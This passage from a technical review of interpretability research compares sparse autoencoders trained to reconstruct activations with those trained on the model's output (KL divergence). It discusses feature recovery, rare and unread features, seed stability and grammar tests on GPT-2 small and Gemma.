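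In one study, small networks learned to report several features of the same input through separate outputs. In the simplest case, the input is a list of 32 binary numbers. The easy feature is the value of one of them, and the hard feature is whether the sum of four others is odd. The trained network reports both perfectly on new data. It also reads both from its last hidden layer in the same way, so the two features play the same role from that layer on. Yet the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5%, according to a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*.

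The network used the faint direction to produce its answers. When Lampinen and colleagues pushed activations along the direction for one feature, they could flip the network's answer about that feature on every test input without changing its answer about the other feature. The hard feature needed a smaller push, as one would expect if the network represents it more faintly.

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning, since training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A hard feature can also be computed in several ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. Features present in 10% of inputs explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Part of that difference is arithmetic, since an on-or-off feature of strength $f$ that fires on a fraction $r$ of inputs has variance $r(1-r)f^2$, which is $0.09f^2$ at 10% and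 $0.25f^2$ at 50%. In one set of image experiments with a common type of network, shape explained more variance than color, although the network learned color faster. The bias therefore does not always favor the easy feature, and no simple correction would turn variance into a measure of importance.

If two features are each present half the time and one has ten times the variance of the other, it is about 3.2 times as strong. Suppose the sparsity penalty is larger than the reconstruction error saved by representing the hard feature, but smaller than the error saved by representing the easy one. A dictionary trained on reconstruction would then keep the easy feature and drop the hard one, and the network's hard output would be no better than chance. Dropping either feature would raise KL divergence substantially, because it would ruin one of the outputs. Lampinen and colleagues raise this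 concern about SAEs but did not train any.

Their closest test used principal components, the directions that give the lowest squared error for a fixed number of directions. With two components, the network's output was still perfect on the easy feature, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one. This shows that squared error favors the easy feature. It gives little evidence about how often a large SAE would lose the hard one, because an SAE has many more directions available and limits only how many are active at once.

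### Rare features and the limits of training

The earlier argument also implied that a dictionary with enough latents would learn a rare feature if it reduces the loss enough each time it fires. Ordinary training seems to fall well short of this. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each dictionary 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so it had room for every feature.

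When the features' firing rates ranged from about three in a million to six in a hundred, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while JumpReLU and two variants of TopK recovered 7–9%, almost all of which were among the most frequent. Rarity alone does not explain the low recovery, because when every feature fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% but the other three types recovered almost none. One of them recovered 3 of the 3,200 features while explaining about two-thirds of the variance.

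Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested features that tend to occur together, which theory predicts a dictionary will merge. None of 200 trained SAEs merged the features or recovered all of them. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but they used about ten times as many active latents as active features, and the typical best match between a latent and a feature had a cosine of only 0.5 to 0.7. Predictions about the lowest possible loss, including those about absorption, may therefore be poor guides to what training produces.

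*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) explains why rare features are slow to learn. Training improves a latent's direction only on inputs where the latent is active. For a feature that doesn't overlap with others, the average update is proportional to its firing rate, so plain gradient descent takes 10,000 times as long to learn a feature that fires once in 100,000 inputs as one that fires once in ten. Adam, the optimizer used to train most SAEs, reduces this gap but doesn't remove it. With 16,384 features whose frequency is inversely proportional to their rank, the slowest direction takes at least 16,384 times as long to learn as the fastest under gradient descent, and at least 128 times as long in a simplified analysis of Adam.

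Their alternative, BeFOND, has no encoder. For each input, it repeatedly updates its estimate of which latents are active, letting overlapping latents suppress one another. It also rescales dictionary updates to compensate for latents that fire rarely. Vafaii and colleagues prove that the compensation is exact when the model's assumptions about how often latents fire, alone and together, match the data.

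*SynthSAEBench* (2026) is a benchmark with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. With one latent per feature, BeFOND matched the true directions there more closely than any SAE tested, and it was also better at detecting the rarest quarter of features. Because BeFOND changes both how latents activate and how they learn, the comparison with ordinary SAEs doesn't isolate the effect of its correction for rarity. Versions of BeFOND that used ordinary gradient steps recovered the features less well, even with more updates to the dictionary.

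These results suggest that reconstruction-trained dictionaries miss some rare features because of the optimizer. Switching to KL would not remove this problem, because KL training also averages its updates over tokens. KL training should help when a rare feature has a large effect on the output, since the update grows with that effect, but none of these experiments tested this.

### Latents that match a feature but never fire

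A latent whose direction closely matches a feature may still fail to detect it, because the encoder determines when the latent fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests direction and detection separately in a toy model that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and is trained to reconstruct all 32. Each feature is absent 95% of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training puts more weight on some features than others, and the model learned to represent the 22 with the most weight and drop the other 10.

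Bal trained TopK dictionaries with 128 latents on the 8-dimensional activations and counted a feature as recovered if its direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with some latent's direction. With four active latents, the dictionary recovered all 22 features in each of three runs. With 13, it recovered only 11% on average, although its squared error was about 34 times lower. On average only about one of the 22 features is present at a time, so the second dictionary had many spare latents. Using them to reduce the error made the dictionary match the true features less closely.

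For the causal test, Bal intervened on the best-matching latent for each feature in two ways. *Ablation* presents the feature alone, sets the latent to zero and measures how far the model's output for that feature falls, compared with the other outputs. *Steering* leaves the feature absent, turns the latent on and measures how far that output rises. Bal calls a match causally inert if the latent never fires on 500 inputs that contain the feature, in which case ablation has no effect.

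| | Good dictionary (4 active latents) | Degraded dictionary (13 active latents) |
|---|---|---|
| Original run: inert among all 22 best matches | 2 | 17 |
| Original run: inert matches with cosine of at least 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
| Repeat run: features recovered at 0.90 | 22 | 18 |
| Repeat run: inert among those recovered | 2 | 3 |

Bal writes in the abstract that the 17 features passed the 0.90 threshold, but only one of them did. The other 16 were poor matches, so it is not very surprising that their latents did not fire. In the repeat run, which used the same settings with stricter control of numerical randomness, the degraded dictionary recovered far more features. Bal attributes the change to training converging to different weights. In both runs, even the good dictionary had two inert matches with cosines above 0.999, a smaller but more interesting finding.

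The cause is a pair of features that point in opposite directions, called an antipodal pair. In the earlier example, a single number stores two features, where the first adds 1 and the second subtracts 1. If a latent has direction +1 and an encoder weight of 1, the encoder computes 1 when the first feature is present, and the latent fires. When the second is present, the encoder computes −1, ReLU changes this to 0, and the latent stays off. If one ignores the sign, the latent's direction matches both features perfectly, so both count as recovered.

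The same latent can still steer the second feature. Setting it by hand to −1, a value the encoder never produces, adds exactly the second feature's direction to the activation. Bal therefore distinguishes *read-inert* latents, which can't detect a feature, from *write-inert* ones, which can't steer it. The two dictionaries in the repeat run contained five antipodal cases in total. In all five, ablating the latent did nothing, while steering it moved the intended output 143 to 310 times as much as the other outputs.

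An auditor who chose a latent by its direction and used it as an alarm would miss the second feature completely. The dictionary may still represent that feature, because Bal tested only the best match for each feature, and another latent might point the opposite way with a slightly lower score. A rough estimate suggests that other latents were probably reconstructing the features that the best matches failed to detect. Each feature is present 5% of the time, and its squared value then averages one third. If its direction has length one, leaving it out adds about 0.017 to the average squared error, but the good dictionary's total error was only about 0.011.

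Bal also ran a small check on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 hand-written concepts such as astronomy and beekeeping. Because the true directions weren't available, Bal estimated each one from eight prompts that contained the concept and eight that didn't, and lowered the matching threshold to a cosine of 0.5. Seven concepts had a match above the threshold, and one of those matches never fired, but seven is too few to estimate a rate. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which may reflect the estimated directions more than the SAE.

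### Adding a causal term to the loss

In Bal's toy model, all the features affect the output, and the failures are in the latents. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) found latents that fire at the right times but have no apparent effect. They trained two-layer transformers on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and simple English sentences. Each grammar indicates what a model has to track, such as how many more expressions it needs to complete a formula. This is weaker ground truth than Bal's, since a grammar doesn't specify how the network encodes these variables.

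Menon and colleagues trained SAEs on squared error at the output of the first layer and listed ten latents whose activations correlated with such variables at 0.81 to 0.999. They then clamped latents, holding them at a fixed value while the model generated text. None of the latents they report clamping in these ordinary dictionaries had the expected effect. One latent fired when exactly one more expression was needed, but in four test sequences the model always produced the required number of expressions, whether the latent was clamped to its maximum, to zero or to the negative of its maximum. Clamping the latents for parts of speech did not visibly change which kinds of words the model produced or whether its sentences were grammatical.

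The model must still keep some count to complete its expressions. On average, 99.9% of its expressions remained valid with dictionaries of the same type inserted, so the count apparently reached the second layer through other latents. The clamped latent may have been one of several redundant latents carrying the count, or it may only have correlated with the count. Menon and colleagues clamped one latent at a time in these dictionaries, so their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

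They then added a causal term to the loss. For each token, they found the other token in the same sequence with the most similar latent activations, mixed the two sets of activations in a random proportion and ran the rest of the network on the mixture. The term penalizes any difference between the resulting logits and the same mixture of the two tokens' separate logits. This rewards latents whose effects on the output are close to linear. Unlike KL training, it doesn't compare the output with the original network's.

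With this term, clamping had predictable effects for three parts of speech. Turning up adjective latents produced more nouns, which always follow adjectives in this grammar. Turning up verb latents produced fewer verbs, and turning up adverb latents also shifted the next word as the grammar predicts. Large shifts made many sentences ungrammatical.

With the causal term, however, Menon and colleagues no longer found interpretable latents for the bracket and arithmetic languages, although ordinary training had found latents for bracket depth and for the expression count. In English they found none for conjunctions, which ordinary training had also represented. Their explanation is that what follows an adjective, verb or adverb in this grammar doesn't depend on its position, so the network can predict it without attention, whereas counting and bracket matching depend on attention, whose effects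 are far from linear. A loss term meant to favor causally important features thus seems to have hidden some that the task requires. KL doesn't favor linear effects in this way, so behavior-trained dictionaries need not miss the same features.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests a different way of training on computation. In its model, the output of an MLP layer is a sum of known vectors, one for each active neuron. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, matched these vectors with an average cosine similarity 52.6% higher than an SAE trained only to reconstruct the output. The transcoder benefits from receiving the layer's input, but it is still trained to match only that layer's output. The result supports training on what a layer computes, but it isn't direct evidence about whether matching the model's final predictions would help.

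### An untested prediction about unread and dormant features

None of these experiments trains a dictionary on KL divergence and then checks whether it has kept a planted unread or dormant feature. Korznikov, Plascencia, Vafaii and their colleagues used synthetic data with no later layers, so there are no predictions to preserve. Bal's toy model has an output but uses every feature it represents, and Bal trained all the dictionaries on reconstruction. These studies leave open whether behavior training drops unread features, as Braun and colleagues intend it to.

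A direct test would take little compute. One could take the network that Lampinen and colleagues trained on an easy and a hard feature and delete the output for the hard one. The last hidden layer would still encode the hard feature, but the remaining output wouldn't use it. A dictionary trained on KL for the remaining output should drop the feature, while one trained on squared error should keep it if the sparsity penalty is low enough. To test a dormant feature, one could train a network to change its answer when a particular input pattern appears, then leave that pattern out of the dictionary's training data. Neither dictionary should learn a dedicated latent for the pattern, but the theory doesn't predict which is more likely to have another latent that responds to it.

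## The first direct comparison, on GPT-2 small

Braun and colleagues made the first direct comparison of the two kinds of training in a language model in their paper on end-to-end dictionaries, posted in May 2024. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues had trained sparse codebooks, a similar kind of dictionary, on a model's output, but they also had to retrain the model, so the codebooks were for an altered network. Braun and colleagues left GPT-2 small unchanged and trained only the dictionaries. The version they published at NeurIPS later in 2024 adds a test on English grammar.

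They trained dictionaries on the residual stream just before layers 2, 6 and 10, counting the network's 12 layers from zero. Every dictionary started with 46,080 latents, 60 for each entry of the activation, and used a ReLU encoder with an L1 penalty. They trained on 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens each, about 410 million tokens in total, from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages.

At each layer, Braun and colleagues compared training on squared error, on KL alone, and on KL plus squared error at later layers (called "hybrid" in this section). For each objective, they varied the strength of the sparsity penalty to get a curve of cross-entropy increase against L0. They had tuned most of the other settings for squared error and reused them for the other two objectives, so the comparison probably favors squared error slightly.

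### Fewer active latents for the same predictions

The table shows runs that harm the model's predictions by similar amounts at each layer. A latent counts as live if it fires at least once on 500,000 tokens.

| Layer | Objective | L0 | Live latents | Cross-entropy increase | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 | 3 h 45 min |
| 2 | KL alone | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 | 12 h 24 min |
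| 2 | Hybrid | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 | 12 h 30 min |
| 6 | Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 | 4 h 45 min |
| 6 | KL alone | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 | 11 h 20 min |
| 6 | Hybrid | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 | 11 h 24 min |
| 10 | Squared error | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 | 5 h 19 min |
| 10 | KL alone | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 | 10 h 12 min |
| 10 | Hybrid | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 | 10 h 20 min |

At layer 6, the KL-only dictionary harmed the model's predictions about as much with 27.5 active latents as the reconstruction-trained one did with 69.4. The hybrid used 36.8 but harmed predictions less, so comparing L0 alone overstates the gap between the two behavior-trained dictionaries. For any L0 between 50 and 300, both types raised cross-entropy by less than 45% as much as the reconstruction-trained dictionaries did. The advantage looks smaller at layer 10, where a reconstruction-trained dictionary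 with 75 active latents raised cross-entropy by 0.202 and a KL-only one with 62 raised it by 0.131.

Braun and colleagues enlarged the layer 6 reconstruction-trained dictionary to 76,800 latents and, separately, doubled its training text. Neither change noticeably improved its curve, so the gap remained. KL training had a similar advantage on a one-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The researchers did not run significance tests on the curves because that would have taken too much compute, but repeating a sample of runs with a second random seed gave similar results.

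Some of the gap may come from shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty, rather than from differences in the features the dictionaries learned. A dictionary trained on KL can adjust for the effect of shrinkage on the output in ways that one trained on squared error cannot.

The hybrid dictionaries sometimes preserved predictions better than the KL-only dictionaries. At layer 2, with about 18 active latents each, the hybrid raised cross-entropy by 0.039 and the KL-only dictionary by 0.043. If training had reached the lowest possible loss, the KL-only dictionary should have done at least as well, because the hybrid was also trained to match later activations. The difference is small, but it suggests that the KL-only dictionaries had not fully converged and that matching later activations makes training easier.

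The counts of live latents are harder to interpret than L0. Higher learning rates reduced the counts for all three objectives with little harm to the predictions, and larger initial dictionaries increased them. The hybrid's 15,000 live latents at layer 6 are therefore not an estimate of how many features the network uses there.

Braun and colleagues reported that training on the output took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training on squared error. The ratio was highest at layer 2, because training on squared error runs the network only as far as the dictionary, which is quick at an early layer. These times are for single dictionaries on one GPU. They leave out the saving from sharing stored activations among several reconstruction-trained dictionaries, which accounts for a factor of six in Karvonen's estimate. Braun and colleagues suggested saving time by starting from a reconstruction-trained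 dictionary, and later work on short fine-tuning took up this idea.

They also checked whether the latents were still interpretable. GPT-4 Turbo read five passages on which a latent fired strongly and wrote an explanation, and GPT-3.5 Turbo used the explanation to predict the latent's activation values on 20 such passages. With about 200 latents per dictionary, the hybrid and the reconstruction-trained dictionaries scored the same at similar L0. At similar cross-entropy increase, the hybrid scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, with no significant difference at layer 10. Since the advantage disappears at equal L0, it probably comes from having fewer active latents. The published scores do not cover the KL-only dictionaries, so the paper's claim that the new training does not reduce interpretability is supported only by the hybrid's scores.

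### What the later layers received

With the KL-only dictionaries, the model made similar predictions from very different activations. Their squared error was much higher than that of the reconstruction-trained dictionaries, at the dictionary's own layer and at every later one. The hybrid's error at later layers was close to that of the reconstruction-trained dictionary, as expected, since the hybrid's loss includes that error.

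Much of the difference was in length. The table gives the length of the reconstruction divided by the length of the original activation, averaged over every token except the first in each passage.

| Objective | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| KL alone | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Hybrid | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

The earlier argument about normalization predicts this pattern, including the stronger shrinkage at later layers. Fewer layers remain after them to add full-sized vectors to the shrunken residual stream. The KL-only dictionary shrank activations most at layer 10, even though its sparsity coefficient there was half that at layer 6.

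Length explains only part of the error. When Braun and colleagues rescaled all activations to a standard length before comparing them, the behavior-trained dictionaries improved greatly, but the dictionaries' ranking by error did not change. Both kinds of behavior-trained dictionary reproduced the direction of the original activation less well than the reconstruction-trained dictionary, which benefited from having about twice as many active latents.

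The first token of each passage complicates the squared-error comparison. Its activation at layer 6 has a length of about 3,000, far longer than at other positions. The KL-only dictionary reproduces only 11% of that length, while the hybrid reproduces 99%. The KL-only dictionary's squared error on this one token is therefore at least $(0.89 \times 3{,}000)^2$, or about 7 million. Averaged over 1,024 tokens, that is about 7,000 per token, equivalent to an error vector of length 83 at every token. If the published averages include the first token, it could account for a good share of the KL-only dictionary's error.

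Braun and colleagues take the large errors as a sign that the network may be reaching its usual predictions by a different computation. The errors are also consistent with the same computation running on a stream that has lost the parts later layers don't read. Squared error can't distinguish these cases because it weights read and unread directions equally. Later perturbation experiments on the same dictionaries give more direct evidence.

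### Different latents from each random seed

Braun and colleagues trained two dictionaries of each kind at layer 6, using different random seeds, which changed both the initial weights and the sample of text. For every latent in one dictionary, they found the latent with the most similar direction in the other dictionary of the same kind. The two reconstruction-trained dictionaries closely resembled each other, and so did the two hybrids. The two KL-only dictionaries were quite different from each other, although they preserved predictions about equally well.

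One harmless explanation, based on the theory, is that the latents might fire on the same text and have the same effect, and differ only in the unread parts of their directions. Apollo Research, the AI safety organization behind most of the work, posted a summary of the paper on the Alignment Forum, and a reader tested this explanation in the comments. The reader compared the tokens on which latents fire using Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does. If two latents each fire on 100 tokens and share 50 of them, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

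The KL-only dictionaries overlapped much less between seeds. The reader also largely reproduced the original comparison of directions and concluded that the paper's claim was "substantiated". Unread parts of the decoder directions therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The two dictionaries divide the text among their latents differently, so an auditor who finds a useful latent in one may not find it in the other.

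Incomplete training may partly explain the differences between seeds. Training on twice as much text slightly improved the KL-only dictionary and reduced the number of live latents it needed for the same performance, whereas the other two kinds had mostly stopped improving. Braun and colleagues did not test whether longer training also makes dictionaries from different seeds more similar.

The stability of reconstruction-trained dictionaries also depends on the encoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of latents recurred across seeds in a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Meta's Llama 3 8B. Dictionaries with ReLU and an L1 penalty, which Braun and colleagues used, were more stable than TopK dictionaries even at the same sparsity.

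Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the difference on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted two latents as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. A latent was stable if it had a match in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. With about 60 active latents, 81% of the latents in a ReLU dictionary with an L1 penalty were stable and 0.3% were unstable. For TopK, the figures were 52% and 10%. TopK was less stable but reconstructed the activations better, explaining 89% of their variance compared with 83% for ReLU. Even with longer training, about 8% of TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

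Removing the unstable latents from the reconstruction also harmed next-token predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable latents did. The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and many responded to word fragments or punctuation. Unstable latents from different runs span much the same subspace, even though their individual directions differ, which suggests they are not just noise. In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 true features in a two-dimensional plane, and TopK dictionaries repeatedly recovered the plane but with different directions within it.

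This instability is milder than what KL training allows, because squared error leaves open only how the latents divide up the activation, while KL also leaves open part of their sum. Gerasimov and colleagues studied only reconstruction training, so they did not test whether KL-only dictionaries from different seeds share a subspace. That test would help show how much of the disagreement between those dictionaries is of the milder kind.

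Even when dictionaries are trained only to reconstruct activations, preserving the model's behavior is weak evidence that they share latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries to minimize squared reconstruction error on 5 to 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million. Many of the dictionaries trained on less data preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference. The researchers counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same reference latent with a cosine above 0.7. In one TopK variant on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, 2% of latents were shared after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. For ReLU dictionaries, the shares were 28% and 47%.

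These figures may overstate agreement between independent runs. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same initial weights.

### Which latents differed at layer 6

Braun and colleagues compared the contents of the reconstruction-trained dictionary and the hybrid by plotting their latents together with UMAP, which places similar directions near each other on a flat map. They described seven regions that stood out. The ratio in the last column should be compared with the ratio for the whole dictionaries, because the reconstruction-trained dictionary has about 1.7 times as many live latents as the hybrid.

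| What the latents in the region respond to or promote | Squared error | Hybrid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late positions in the passage | 91 | 18 | 5.1 |
| Boundaries between documents, and some line breaks | 2 | 48 | 0.04 |
| "By" and "from" | 31 | 20 | 1.6 |
| "At" | 19 | 11 | 1.7 |
| Words that open a new idea, such as "Moreover" | 67 | 3 | 22 |
| A second group of such opening words | 8 | 19 | 0.4 |
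| Specific words and phrases | 71 | 41 | 1.7 |

Prepositions are the paper's clearest examples of feature splitting. The hybrid's latents fire on "by" or "from" in many different contexts. The reconstruction-trained dictionary has separate latents for "led by", "killed by", "Posted by" and "step-by-step", and for "at" after words such as "announced". These descriptions fit the earlier prediction about splitting, but the counts add little support because the dictionaries' sizes alone would produce the ratios of 1.6 and 1.7.

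The latents for *late positions* are a better candidate for information that the hybrid drops. A token's position in a long passage is easy to read from its activation but probably matters little for predicting the next word. Braun and colleagues warn that the hybrid may have positional latents elsewhere on the map.

The *opening words* fit this explanation less well. One latent in the reconstruction-trained dictionary fires on full stops in baking recipes and promotes words such as "Then" and "Afterwards". Another fires on full stops and line breaks in technical text and promotes "Additionally" and "Specifically". These latents affect the output, so minimizing KL favors preserving the distinction in the hybrid. The hybrid may preserve it with a different combination of latents, such as one for full stops and another for recipes. The hybrid also has more latents in the second group, which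 offsets some of the shortfall. Over both groups, the ratio is 75 to 22, or 3.4.

The hybrid's 48 latents for *document boundaries* show the opposite pattern, and Braun and colleagues do not explain why. They picked the seven regions for looking unusual, and together the regions contain only about 1% of each dictionary's live latents, so they are not a representative sample.

The fragments of a split feature tend to point in similar directions, so the similarity between latents within a dictionary gives a broader measure of splitting. The average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbor was 0.04 higher in the reconstruction-trained dictionary than in the hybrid, and 0.17 higher than in the KL-only dictionary. The 0.04 difference suggests slightly less splitting in the hybrid. The 0.17 difference is harder to interpret, because arbitrary parts that the model does not read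 would make the directions of KL-only latents less similar even if the latents had similar effects.

### A nearly unread direction at layer 10

The map for layer 10 has a region with 593 latents from the reconstruction-trained dictionary and only 2 from the hybrid. The 593 latents have no obvious topic in common, but they all point partly away from the first principal component of the activations, which is the direction along which the activations vary most.

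This direction ranks first because the first token in each passage has an unusually long activation that points almost exactly along it. Tokens that mark the boundary between documents also have large values along this direction, though smaller than the first token's.

To measure how well each dictionary preserves the direction, Braun and colleagues correlated the activations' components along it before and after reconstruction. For the hybrid, the correlation was 0.996 on first tokens and 0.262 on all others. On those other tokens, even after the best linear rescaling, the reconstruction accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the original component. The reconstruction-trained dictionary did much better. The hybrid also did much better on other principal components.

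To test whether the network uses the lost information, they replaced this component at every position after the first with its value from a random later position in another text. For example, if a token has the value 5 along the direction and the randomly chosen token has the value 8, the intervention adds 3 units of the direction to the original token's activation and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. If later layers used the component, this would change the predictions. The resulting KL divergence was only 0.01, lower than for any of the other 29 leading principal components.

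This is the clearest measured loss of an unread feature because Braun and colleagues tested every part of the claim on a single direction. Activations vary along that direction, the reconstruction-trained dictionary preserves the variation, the hybrid mostly loses it, and later layers barely use it. The result also illustrates their criticism of squared error, because the reconstruction-trained dictionary has 593 latents in this region, almost 2% of its live latents, even though the exact value of the component hardly affects the output.

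The test leaves out first tokens, which are the only reason the direction ranks first. On other tokens, it may vary less than some lower-ranked components. If so, replacing its value would be a smaller change, and a low KL divergence would be less surprising. The replacement values also come from ordinary tokens, so the test shows that variation among ordinary values matters little, but deleting the component or setting it to an extreme value could still cause harm.

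It is not obvious why the hybrid lost the direction. According to the earlier derivation, it should keep strong unread features unless the later-layer term is too weak or a later layer erases them.

The term was weaker at layer 10, where Braun and colleagues set its coefficient $\beta$ to 0.05, compared with 2.5 at layers 2 and 6. Under the loss formula given earlier, an error that persists unchanged has a total weight of $\frac{0.05}{2} \times 1 = 0.025$ at layer 10 and $\frac{2.5}{6} \times 5 \approx 2.08$ at layer 6, about 83 times as much.

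For an unread feature, though, the KL term makes no difference, and the outcome depends on the weight of the later-layer error relative to the sparsity penalty. The sparsity coefficient was much lower at layer 10, at 1.75 instead of 50, so the later-layer term was about a third as strong relative to that penalty as it was at layer 6. That could be enough to lose a feature of moderate strength, but it is a much smaller difference than the one between the later-layer coefficients alone. Retraining the layer 10 hybrid with a larger $\beta$ would help settle the question. If the direction came back, the low weight was the cause.

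For safety, the example mainly shows that such a loss can happen. Nobody has found a meaning in the values along this direction on ordinary tokens, so an auditor would have no known reason to need them. Braun and colleagues found the direction because it produced a conspicuous cluster, so we can't infer how many other unread directions the hybrid dropped or whether any of them were interpretable. The KL divergence is an average over ordinary web text, so it could hide a strong effect on a few unusual inputs. A more relevant test would repeat the measurements on a direction with known content, such as whether a prompt looks like a safety test.

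### Did optimizing the measure spoil it?

Braun and colleagues answered the charge of optimizing their own measure by arguing that a good explanation of a network should account for its performance. One way to test this answer is to compare the dictionaries on measures that their losses don't include. The KL-only dictionaries do badly on agreement between seeds, while the hybrid does well on both agreement and interpretability.

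The grammar test, another such measure, uses four kinds of sentence, with 1,000 examples of each, in which the model has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. In "The secretaries near the cars have", for instance, a phrase separates the two. The score is the average gap between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms, scaled so that the untouched model gets 100% and a model with its whole residual stream ablated gets 0%. A score above 100% means the model has become more confident in the correct verb, which is also a departure from its original behavior.

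Braun and colleagues called the results inconclusive because no objective was best across layers and sentence types. Averaging the distance from 100% over the four sentence types makes a pattern somewhat easier to see.

| Average distance from 100%, in percentage points | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dictionaries with similar L0* | | | |
| Squared error | 4.5 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
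| KL alone | 1.1 | 2.7 | 7.0 |
| Hybrid | 4.4 | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| *Dictionaries with similar cross-entropy increase* | | | |
| Squared error | 1.8 | 7.1 | 11.1 |
| KL alone | 2.0 | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| Hybrid | 2.7 | 7.9 | 8.8 |

At similar L0, the KL-only dictionary stayed closest to the original model at every layer. Most of this advantage seems to come from its generally better predictions, since the differences are smaller among dictionaries with similar cross-entropy increases. Each average is based on only four scores, so the remaining differences could easily be noise.

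On sentences like the one about the secretaries, the layer 6 hybrid scored 79%, while a reconstruction-trained dictionary with similar L0 scored 93%. But the hybrid did better on web text, where it raised cross-entropy by only 0.124, compared with 0.228 for the other dictionary. A dictionary can therefore do better on average over the training text but worse on a particular skill, which would worry an auditor interested in rare behavior.

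Braun and colleagues also ranked the latents at layer 6 by their effect on the score and kept only the top few, fixing the others at their average values. The KL-only dictionary reached high scores with fewer latents than the hybrid and the reconstruction-trained dictionary, which needed similar numbers. This is an advantage for anyone who wants a short explanation of a behavior. But the KL-only dictionary's latents also change the most from seed to seed, so the short explanation may not be the only one, or may not match how the network produces the behavior.

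Braun and colleagues' answer therefore holds for preserved performance, which carried over to grammar to some extent. It is less convincing for the claim in their title, that the method identifies functionally important features. When a reconstruction-trained dictionary preserves the network's predictions, that is some evidence that it has captured what the network uses, because it wasn't trained to preserve them. The same result from a KL-only dictionary is much weaker evidence, since the two seeds at layer 6 preserved the predictions about equally well with different latents.

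## Later comparisons with short fine-tuning and concept benchmarks

Training a dictionary to preserve the model's output is slow, so Karvonen tested whether a short stage of it at the end is enough. He trained some dictionaries on squared error for 475 million tokens and then on KL divergence plus squared error for 25 million, and others on the combined loss for all 500 million. Dictionaries given the short final stage usually preserved the model's predictions at least as well as those trained on the combined loss throughout. The latter also did worse on several tests of whether latents match concepts a person can name, which auditors usually need them to do.

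### A short final stage

Most of the experiments used TopK dictionaries at the middle of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 latents, of which 20, 40, 80 or 160 were active per token. Karvonen also trained a smaller dictionary, with 80 active latents, on Pythia-160M. Unlike in Braun and colleagues' experiments, full end-to-end training here means minimizing KL divergence plus squared error at the dictionary's own layer from start to finish.

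The combined loss, given earlier, is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL})$, with $\alpha = \mathrm{MSE}/\mathrm{KL}$ recomputed on every batch. This loss has the same value as the squared error, so a sparsity penalty chosen for ordinary training keeps its relative weight in the final stage. Training has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant when computing gradients, because otherwise the gradient would be that of the squared error and KL would have no influence.

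With $\alpha$ fixed in this way, a 1% reduction in KL lowers the loss as much as a 1% reduction in squared error. Suppose the squared error is 100 and the KL divergence is 0.2, so $\alpha$ is 500 and the loss is 100. A change that raises the squared error to 105 and lowers KL to 0.18 reduces the loss to $\frac{1}{2}(105 + 90) = 97.5$. The squared-error term therefore only partly protects unread features, because the final stage could drop one and raise the squared error by 5% if the freed latent lowered KL by 10%.

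The final fine-tuning stage reduced the cross-entropy increase by 20–50%. With 40, 80 or 160 active latents on Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time.

With only 20 active latents, full end-to-end training did better, and the final stage had not finished converging. With 160, training on squared error alone matched or slightly outperformed full end-to-end training, although the final stage still helped. Karvonen suggests that squared error is an easier objective and good enough when many latents can be active. This fits the earlier prediction that training on squared error recovers faint but useful features with more active latents.

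Karvonen also tried a final stage with KL alone. In the plotted results, KL alone and the combined loss preserved predictions on new text almost equally well, although the paper's main text describes the combined loss as more effective. KL alone made the squared error much worse. Keeping the squared-error term therefore improved reconstruction with almost no effect on predictions in this test, which is a good reason to keep it when a dictionary may later be used in a safety audit.

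### Adapting the network to the dictionary

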